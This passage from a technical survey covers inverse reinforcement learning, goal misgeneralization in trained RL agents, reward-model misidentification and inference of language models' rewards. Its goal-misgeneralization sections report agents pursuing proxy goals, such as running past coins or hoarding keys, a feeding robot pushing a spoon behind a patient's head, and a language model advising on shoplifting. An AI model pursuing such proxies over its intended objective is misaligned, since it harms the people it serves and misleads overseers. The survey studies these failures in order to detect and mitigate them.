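For the two simulated runners, Hopper and Half Cheetah, the benefit came from having several environments, and random ones did at least as well as chosen ones. Choosing the environments helped in the maze and with Swimmer. But Swimmer is a poor test of rewards, because a policy that copied the expert beat every learned reward by a wide margin. The changes to Swimmer's body and to gravity evidently didn't require different behaviour.

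In the continuous maze, ordinary adversarial IRL did not improve significantly with more trajectories from the same environment. The version that chose its environments improved steadily and levelled off at about 65% of the expert's performance after 25 trajectories. Its drawback is computing time, because the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Choosing the environment with the most to reveal

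Unlike the environment design method, a later active method by Villin and colleagues has a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. In each round, the learner selects one environment from a fixed list and receives demonstrations in it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the expert is entropy-regularised.

They measure the information in an environment P by the curvature of the best policy's value as a function of the reward weights, given by the matrix of second derivatives $H_P$. If $H_P$ is large in some direction, a small change of the weights in that direction clearly changes the expert's behaviour, and a few demonstrations will reveal it. If $H_P$ is zero in that direction, the change does not affect behaviour, so no amount of data from P can reveal it. Two such directions are potential shaping and the reward in places the agent cannot reach.

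For a single choice between two actions, the curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action. It is highest when the expert is equally likely to take either action. An expert who takes one action 99% of the time reveals which action is better, but very little about how much better it is.

Curvatures add up over rounds. Let $H_k$ be the total after k rounds. The learner's uncertainty about the weights has the shape of an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where $H_k$ is large and wide where it is small. The *information gain* of an environment compares what matters there with what the learner already knows:

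$$g_k(P) = \max_v \frac{v^\top H_P\, v}{v^\top H_k\, v}$$

The maximum is over all directions v that at least one environment on the list can reveal. Villin and colleagues prove that the learned reward's loss in environment P is at most proportional to $g_k(P)$. So the environment with the most left to reveal is also the one where the current reward has the weakest guarantee, and the learner asks for its next demonstration there. (In their experiments they used a variant that takes all directions into account, not just the worst one.)

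The curvature depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, and a curvature calculated from a bad estimate could lead the learner to choose the wrong environments. The method therefore starts with a *warm-up*, in which the learner goes through the list in order. Once it has some information in every direction that the list can reveal, the estimated curvatures are close enough to the true ones for the proof to work. The required length of the warm-up also depends on the true reward, so in practice the warm-up takes a third of the budget.

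After the warm-up, the worst loss across the list falls as 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the warm-up. For a learner that keeps cycling through the whole list, the best bound the paper proves grows with the length of the list, because the learner keeps returning to environments where it has nothing left to learn.

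### Directions that no environment reveals

For an environment P that is not on the list, the guarantee has a second term:

$$\text{loss in } P \;\lesssim\; \frac{d_* d_U}{N} + g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

The first term, which omits logarithmic factors, shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the list can reveal, and $d_*$ reflects the noise in the demonstrations. In the second term, $g_\perp(P)$ is the curvature of P in directions that no environment on the list reveals, and B is the largest size the observer allows for the reward weights. This term does not depend on N, because in those directions the learner has only its initial assumptions, and its error can reach the limit set by B.

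The mouse on two ordinary moving floors is an extreme case, because no number of demonstrations there can show whether it likes cheese. The walker's possible liking for rain is another such case. Choosing better from the list of environments reduces only the first term, and reducing the second requires adding a different kind of environment to the list.

Villin and colleagues tested transfer to unlisted environments with 20 states and five actions. They built lists of ten environments with deterministic dynamics, some where the pairs were all about equally different and others where the differences varied widely. After 100 demonstrations, they tried each method in 1,000 new environments with random dynamics. The table gives the loss in the worst of these, in hundredths of a unit of reward:

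| Method | Evenly different lists | Unevenly different lists |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Selection made little difference on the even lists, where the active rule visited the environments about equally often. On the uneven lists, it cut the worst loss by about a third compared with round-robin. Behavioural cloning from a single environment did almost as well on those lists as a reward learned by round-robin from ten, so having several environments was not enough if the learner spread its demonstrations badly.

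The angles do not explain the difference between the two columns. The second principal angle averaged 0.57 radians on the uneven lists and only 0.03 on the even ones, although the search that built them had aimed for 0.79. Losses were more than four times as high on the uneven lists, even though the two-expert theorem would suggest better transfer from them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives an upper limit, but it does mean that a large second angle is a poor predictor of success when demonstrations are scarce.

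Dropping the warm-up improved the results in both columns. On the uneven lists, the worst loss over the listed environments rose steadily with the share of rounds spent on the warm-up, and a warm-up of a third of the budget raised it by roughly 15%. Although the proof relies on the warm-up, the learner apparently does not need it, perhaps because the active rule already starts with unexplored directions.

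### What an unsolvable maze reveals

The largest gain came in a set of 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. Three squares in each maze gave a reward for waiting there, and the learner did not know their locations or the size of the rewards. With 20 demonstrations, the active rule without a warm-up reached the same worst-case loss as round-robin selection did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The comparison measures loss in the same 100 mazes the learner could choose from, so it shows faster learning but not transfer to new mazes.

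The theory doesn't fully explain the gain either. The proven limit for active selection is lower than the one for round-robin only if the list has more environments than there are independent directions to learn. These mazes had 245 unknown rewards, one for each combination of square and action, and the smaller problems had 100 unknown rewards and ten environments. So the list was probably too short in both experiments for active selection to have the lower limit.

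About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off all three goals, and the active rule often selected them. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes "yield no information at all", and had counted this against choosing mazes at random. Villin and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, found the opposite. An entropy-regularised expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random. If one of the squares within reach had a reward, the expert would have gone there more often, so its wandering shows that they all have the same reward. One demonstration in an open but unsolvable maze can reveal the rewards of many ordinary squares at once, while an expert that heads straight for a goal in a solvable maze visits only a few of them.

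This only helps if the learner still treats every square as a possible source of reward. It also depends on the model of the expert. An expert who always acts optimally but has no reason to prefer any square could do anything, including walking in circles around one of them. A person in a maze with no way out might give up or keep checking the same wall for a gap, and a learner using the formula would infer that the person likes the wall.

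### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

All these methods first learn a reward and then train a policy on it. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether it is better to do both at once. They consider one source environment with expert demonstrations and one target environment, where the observer has records of which states each action led to but no rewards or expert demonstrations.

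The two-step, or *modular*, estimator fits the source reward, treats it as correct, and solves the planning problem in the target. Its errors come from small inaccuracies in the estimated source and target dynamics, and from fitted source values that don't exactly satisfy their own equation. This last error, called the source residual, carries over directly into the target reward.

The *coupled* estimator solves the source and target equations together. Near the correct solution, this adds a correction to the target equation that cancels, to first order, the effect the source residual would have had on the reward. A residual of size δ has a direct effect proportional to δ on the modular estimate, but its remaining effect on the coupled estimate is of order δ² or smaller. Errors from the estimated dynamics remain. Hao and colleagues warn that the coupled estimator can still be less accurate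 than the modular one on a particular finite sample, because it solves a larger problem.

They compared the two in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, its discount factor and the amount of randomness in the policy. They used 25,000 episodes from the target and 2,500 from the source. At the lowest setting of randomness, coupling reduced the mean squared error in the estimated value of each state from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. At the two higher settings, the loss fell by about 4% and 1%. Coupling therefore made predictions of how well a treatment policy would work much more accurate, but helped only slightly in finding a good policy.

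Hao and colleagues remove the ambiguity about the reward by assuming that the reward for giving no treatment is known in every state. This is equivalent to choosing one potential out of all those that fit the source data. If the assumption is wrong, both estimators converge to the same wrong reward, and the shaping in that reward can mislead the policy in the target, as the walker's stored table did after the rerouting.

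### How far these methods reach

Villin and colleagues proved their results for small environments with a finite number of states, and for rewards that are weighted sums of features known in advance. Their experiments used one feature for each state-action pair, so no plausible reward was missing from the candidates. The learner could simulate every environment on the list, and had to repeatedly compute an optimal policy in each one. They suggest using a neural network's last hidden layer as the features in larger problems, but have not tried it.

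All these experiments used simulated experts. In the active method's experiments, the experts followed the entropy-regularised formula exactly, and the learner knew how random they were. If a real expert is more or less random than the learner assumes, the mismatch adds a loss that can grow with the square of the relative error, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

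## The goals of trained agents (2022 to 2026)

The simulated experts in these experiments pursued exactly the reward that the researchers had given them, but an agent that learns by trial and error may pursue a different goal. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so the agent may learn a *proxy goal*, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers look for proxy goals by testing the trained agent, without further training, in a new environment.

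### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in agents built from deep neural networks. They trained each agent on 100,000 computer-generated video game levels so that it could not rely on memorised moves.

In CoinRun, the agent gets a reward only for touching a coin. It starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place, the agent still dodged the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

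An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was moved. In another maze, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and during testing the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way.

The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

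In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents miss it far less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents go for it anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. It kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region around it during training.

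### Accidental successes

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so partial success doesn't show that the agent is seeking it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on *CoinRun* in the standard way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple script that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one recording, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

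A better baseline is the same agent tested with the coin made invisible, because its skills are the same. Shah and colleagues found that making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the visible coin less often than this kind of baseline predicts, so the coin may have attracted it somewhat.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried a remedy. Their program compared images from 50 new levels that gave no reward with the training images and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person can pick the right one by looking at one image for each. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A company keeps the algorithm that finds the candidates secret, so outsiders can't tell how well it would work on other tasks.

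### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent can fail a test without having the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training, it often had an expert partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that always chose wrong spheres, it followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them. Only the second agent displayed a goal, and it did far worse than an agent moving at random, which usually scores 0 or 1.

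Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a path τ. One is an agent pursuing some reward R, and the other is a "device", a fixed rule d that maps what is in front of it to a move:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralisation means that the true reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. On a 20 × 20 grid, the calculation gave a path that headed straight for the goal's old position a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's. For a path that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start, the probability was 0.07. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and the only possible goals were the squares of the grid. They acknowledge that for larger problems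 the priors are hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

Shah and colleagues define goals more loosely but set a stricter test of competence. They count any task the agent performs well as a goal, whether or not the agent represents it internally. The agent must also be *capable* of the intended task in the new environment, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do that task. Otherwise, they count the failure as a capability failure.

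Some trained agents behave in ways that fall between two goals. In one gridworld, apples earn a point, monsters cost a point, and shields destroy monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, though less single-mindedly than an agent that always preferred shields would. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen monster-free periods and behaved correctly.

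In another gridworld, the agent changed its environment as it became more skilled. It earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it was skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop less.

Language models can learn such shortcuts from a prompt alone. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten worked sums that each had two unknowns. When it then had to add 6 and 2, which involves no unknowns, it first asked "What's 6?" The researchers are less sure that InstructGPT is an example. It gave advice on shoplifting despite being trained to be harmless, but the people rating its answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. In that case, the model's goal matched its training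 and the reward was at fault.

### Differences that come down to chance

The agent's choice of the yellow gem turned out to have a more complicated explanation than a preference for colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed that when the game shrank its image for the agent, lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and their first agent still chose the gem.

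They then trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose it. The researchers attribute this to the agent receiving its picture as separate red, green and blue channels, with yellow showing up in both red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green channel will miss a red line but recognise a green one, and which channel it uses is arbitrary. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

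They plotted each preference against competence, measured by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object. Trained agents took about 4 steps and random agents took 96. The analysis also corrected for accidents, because an agent heading for one object steps on a second, invisible one about 20% of the time. Choosing an object 80% of the time therefore counts as a full preference.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A tester who examined a handful of agents would probably have missed it. The result of testing one agent may not hold for another, even one trained the same way.

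### Seeking out the levels that expose a proxy

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when training only rarely includes levels that reveal the difference between a proxy goal and the true goal. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true reward by more than C. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so training on it never discourages the proxy. In a *proxy-distinguishing shift*, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

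In practice, ordinary training maximizes average reward only to within some margin ε. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can end with this agent, and its average loss in deployment can exceed βC. For example, if one training level in 100 is distinguishing, ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, an agent within 0.01 of the highest average reward in training could lose more than 0.45 on average in deployment. The theorem proves that this outcome is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

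Their remedy is to minimise *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An adversary picks the mix of levels Λ where the regret G is greatest, and the agent trains to reduce it:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\; G(\pi; \Lambda)$$

If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to go to the cheese. A short proof bounds the agent's regret in deployment. An agent that can see the whole level can, in principle, act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero therefore has an expected regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in deployment. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the proxy is. The idea resembles the IRL method that requests demonstrations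 in the environment where the learner's best policy has the greatest expected loss.

The experiments used three gridworlds: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right goal in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that had worked in CoinRun therefore does not hold for every game. The regret-based methods trained agents on a stored set of levels where their estimated regret was high. In the corner game, all of these methods taught the right goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing.

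The methods failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because the adversary seldom found one to store. One method, ACCEL, also edits stored levels, but in the main experiments its edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could do this, ACCEL taught agents the right goal even when the original training levels included no distinguishing ones.

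The other problem was estimating regret, which requires knowing the best possible reward. When the researchers calculated that reward exactly, ACCEL worked at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. Otherwise, the program used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in the level as its estimate. In distinguishing levels of the chest game, chests are scarce, so an agent rarely gets a high score by luck. The program therefore underestimated the regret and neglected these levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

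The method also assumes that trainers can run distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. The first assumption fails under complete goal-environment ambiguity, where no available level is distinguishing. The second fails in Friedl and colleagues' example, where an engineer misjudges exactly the code that would expose the wrong objective.

### Reward models that latch onto the wrong feature

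A reward learned from human preferences can be wrong in just those places. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fitted reward models to 52,326 comparisons between pairs of robot movements. The comparisons came from a known true reward, and the models received all the information they needed to work it out. The models predicted new comparisons very well, but agents trained on them did badly:

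| Task | Comparisons predicted correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the movements in the data approached the patient's mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a low *signed* difference between spoon and mouth instead of a short distance. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

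In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so bad optimisation was not the cause. The agent reached unfamiliar states just by optimising the reward, though nobody had altered the dynamics. A reward model can therefore face a change of environment without anyone arranging one.

For the reaching robot, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles drastically improved the results. More accurate prediction of comparisons did not reliably indicate a better policy, and in some experiments it accompanied a worse one. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the reward is correct throughout training but the agent still learns a different goal. An agent trained on human preferences can have both problems.

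### Preferences that training did not set

These experiments mostly set one suspected proxy against the intended goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) mapped agents' preferences much more widely and tried to predict them from the agents' training. Their agents moved through random 8 × 8 mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object of a given colour and shape. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible training goals.

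Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each, then retrained copies of each agent on each of eight goals, which produced 96 more. Another 190 agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze for at least part of their training, bringing the total to 298. For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 possible objects. Every agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs of objects.

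Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between, say, a green ring and a blue plus. It could have chosen erratically, or in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young tested for this with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. Each object gets one score V for a given agent, and the agent should choose A over B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

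An object that scores 100 points higher than another has a 64% chance of being chosen over it. The scores were fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs, then used to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs, excluding near-ties, in which the agent chose the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

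Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only a little about diamonds. The general preference for shape differs from Langosco and colleagues' result with the gem, but the objects differ too. Yellow occupies two of the picture's channels, while Brown and Young's red and blue occupy one each. Brown and Young used one kind of network and a single random seed per agent, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, and the seed may explain some of an individual agent's preferences.

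Agents kept some preferences from earlier training goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds after the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the old preference interfered with forming a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

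### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model. It gives each agent ten hidden numbers **w**, as many as there are colours and shapes, although the network itself has 4.8 million weights. The value of an object with features φ is φ · S**w**, where the matrix S describes how readily agents learn each feature and how far they confuse one feature with another. The model simulates training by adjusting **w** to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. If a stage of training runs to completion, the result is

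$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{w}_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S\mathbf{w}_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi$$

where $\mathbf{w}_0$ holds the numbers before that stage. The goal's value rises to a target of 1/τ, and then learning stops. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at 0, and agents learn every feature equally well without confusing any:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
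|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the later training doesn't lower the value of blue or diamonds, so both values persist. In the third row, the red cross is already worth 1 because it is red, so training adds only 1 more, which red and cross share. Swapping the order swaps the values of the two shapes. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking", in which a signal the animal has already learned prevents it from learning a new one.

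The full model has 57 adjustable parameters, shared by all 298 agents. In the fitted model, crosses influenced preferences most, with a strength of 8.9, followed by rings and plusses at 6.1. Blue had a strength of 4.8, red 4.5 and diamonds 3.5. Black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest of the features used in training goals, at 1.6.

The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. Its accuracy was 79.03% when Brown and Young considered only the relative rates of reaching the two objects, ignoring how often the agent reached neither. Both accuracies were measured on data used to fit the model, but its error was almost the same on agents left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted agents with two stages far better than chance.

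A version given only the last stage of training did clearly worse, at 77.28%, so earlier training matters. A version given both stages without their order reached 87.10%. The order had little effect on overall accuracy, though it had a large effect on some agents.

### Whether these are real objectives

The case for calling these preferences objectives is that 24 scores are enough to summarise an agent's choices in 276 environments it never trained in, and that its training history predicts many of those choices before testing. There would be no reason to expect either if agents had only learned habits tied to their training mazes.

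But a consistent ranking doesn't require a goal in any deeper sense. An agent that turned towards whichever object stood out most to its network would also have consistent preferences, because one object would stand out more in every pair. The fitted strengths match this reading well, since they measure how readily the network picks up each feature.

A single agent can also contain conflicting goals. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's learning. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not the coin was in view, and the highest values when the agent was touching the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor with the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it. Inferring the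 agent's goal from the critic would therefore have led to the wrong prediction, and neither the actor nor the critic had learned the intended goal of reaching the coin.

Shah and colleagues accept that on their definition an agent has no unique goal, only goals that fit its behaviour in a given setting. Researchers could instead inspect the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) trains policies as decision trees, whose if-then rules a person can read, and includes a case study on using them to detect goal misgeneralisation. The networks in the maze experiments are far too large to read this way.

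Behaviour could still help to separate a valued object from an eye-catching one. Amin and Singh's experimenter moved the walls of a maze to see how much farther an agent would walk for one square than for another. An agent that values crosses should walk farther to reach one, and the extra distance should grow with its score. Brown and Young placed their objects at random, so their scores average over distance and don't show whether the agents would walk the extra distance.

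## Inferring a language model's objective from its choices (2024 to 2026)

Brown and Young ran each agent through thousands of mazes to map its preferences. A language model makes a choice every time it answers a prompt, so an observer can collect as many choices as they like and treat the model as the expert whose objective IRL tries to infer. An observer can learn different things from a model that only replies than from one that also acts.

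### One reply at a time

In the simplest set-up, the prompt is the state, the whole reply is a single action, and then the episode ends. Because no state follows the reply, the observer cannot mistake the future reward an action leads to for its immediate reward.

Developers often train a model to maximise a reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the same model before this stage of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train models directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their derivation also shows what an observer can infer. For a prompt x, training looks for the reply probabilities π(y|x) that maximise

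$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. Now define a second set of probabilities, π_r. To get them, multiply each reply's probability under the reference model by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divide by Z(x), the number that makes the results add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π_r. The divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only if they are the same. So the best policy is π_r itself, and taking logarithms gives

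$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

An observer who knows β and can look up both models' probabilities can calculate the first term. The second is unknown but is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so the observer can identify the reward up to one constant per prompt. (With a uniform reference model, this is Cao and colleagues' formula without the future.)

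Suppose the reference model answers a question bluntly 80% of the time and politely 20% of the time, and the trained model does each half the time. With β = 0.1, the reward for the polite answer is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, higher than for the blunt one. An observer who ignored the reference model would conclude that the two answers have equal reward, and one who thought β was 0.2 would infer a difference twice as large as the true one.

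The constant amounts to a preference for some prompts over others. It cannot affect the replies of a model that answers one prompt at a time, because such a model has no influence over which prompts arrive. It could matter for a model that can steer a conversation towards the prompts it prefers.

Another weakness of the formula is that it produces a reward for any two models that give every reply some probability, whether or not training reached its optimum. Unlike in the example of the mouse with two doors, there is no leftover equation that could show that no reward fits.

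### Acting over many steps

A model actually writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the log-ratio means if each token counts as an action:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The terms in V are potential shaping without a discount, so the observer can't tell how much of the log-ratio is reward for this token and how much is the value of what the token makes possible. This problem disappears when the log-ratios are summed over a whole reply. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so the values in between cancel, and the only V term left is a constant for the prompt.

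Tools can break this cancellation. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, studied models that solve mathematics problems by writing code, running it and reading the output. Summed over H steps, the total reward u of an episode is

$$u = \beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \left(V(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{h+1})\right]\right)$$

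The last sum is the agent's luck, the difference between how good each new state was and how good the new state would be on average. It is zero if the agent's actions determine the tool's output, as they usually do when code runs, but not if the output is random, for example because it comes from a person.

Suppose an agent can either answer immediately for a reward of 0 or search first, which leads to the right answer and a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and earns nothing in the rest. With β = 1 and a reference model that picks each option half the time, the agent searches 69% of the time. The log-ratio is the same whether the search succeeds or fails, because the agent made the same choice. The luck term adds 0.2 when the search succeeds and subtracts 0.8 when it fails, but the observer can't calculate it because they don't know the values.

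The 69% also fits an agent that gets a reward of 0.8 for searching, whatever it finds. If the search tool's success rate falls to 10%, an agent rewarded for right answers should search 52% of the time, while one rewarded for searching should still search 69% of the time. As with the mouse and the sticking door, the change distinguishes the two only if the expert adapts to it. A deployed language model normally keeps the same weights when its tools change, so it might keep searching as often as before out of habit, or because it has no information that the tool got worse.

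The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists further differences between tool use and single replies: with tools, the effects of actions are typically unknown, rewards may come late, and some actions cannot be undone. *rePIRL* (2026) infers rewards for individual tokens from an expert's reasoning, but the experiments that checked an inferred objective by retraining used short, single replies.

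### Recovering a reward for harmless text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward with a method that separates toxic from non-toxic text by the widest possible margin. The inferred rewards classified 84% and 89% of test sentences correctly.

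Retraining the original smaller model on its inferred reward cut the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the true reward. For the larger model, the true reward only reduced it from 23.7% to 22.2%, so reaching 22.3% with the inferred reward was a weak test. Many different rewards also fitted about equally well. Some gave toxic text large penalties, while others mainly gave harmless text large bonuses. Joselowitz and colleagues saw this as a strength because a developer could choose among them.

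Several of the same researchers took the opposite view a year later. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) treat the ambiguity as something an auditor should measure and reduce. They again start with a baseline model and an expert trained from it with a toxicity classifier. Both models continue the same prompts with about 20 tokens of text, which gives one pair of continuations per prompt. The reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model's internal representation of the text. The probability that the expert's continuation $o^+$ beats the baseline's $o^-$ is

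$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left(R(o^+) - R(o^-)\right)}}$$

where α is a fixed number. This looks like an arbitrary choice, but it follows from the formula for single replies if the baseline is the reference model and training reached its optimum. Given two continuations, one from each model, the log-odds that a particular one is the expert's are then exactly the difference in reward divided by β. The constant for the prompt cancels.

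Bayes' rule turns the pairs into a posterior, a probability distribution over the feature weights. These are the results for two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The helpfulness experts learned from a different reward model:

| Measure | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs predicted correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
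| Chance of ranking a good text above a bad one | 83% | 92% | 70% | 70% |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |

The log-determinant measures the posterior's volume, and lower values mean that fewer rewards remain plausible.

### What a shrinking posterior means

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the starting point for the next, and the posterior shrank every time. On the 1B model, the log-determinant was −196 with one round of inference and −897 with five. They take this as evidence that the ambiguity is going away.

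Accuracy on pairs was nearly the same, at 76.0% for one round and 75.2% for five, but the five-round version was better at judging single texts. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior whether the evidence came in one batch or five, so the sequence itself cannot explain the drop, which must come from either more evidence or the approximation used.

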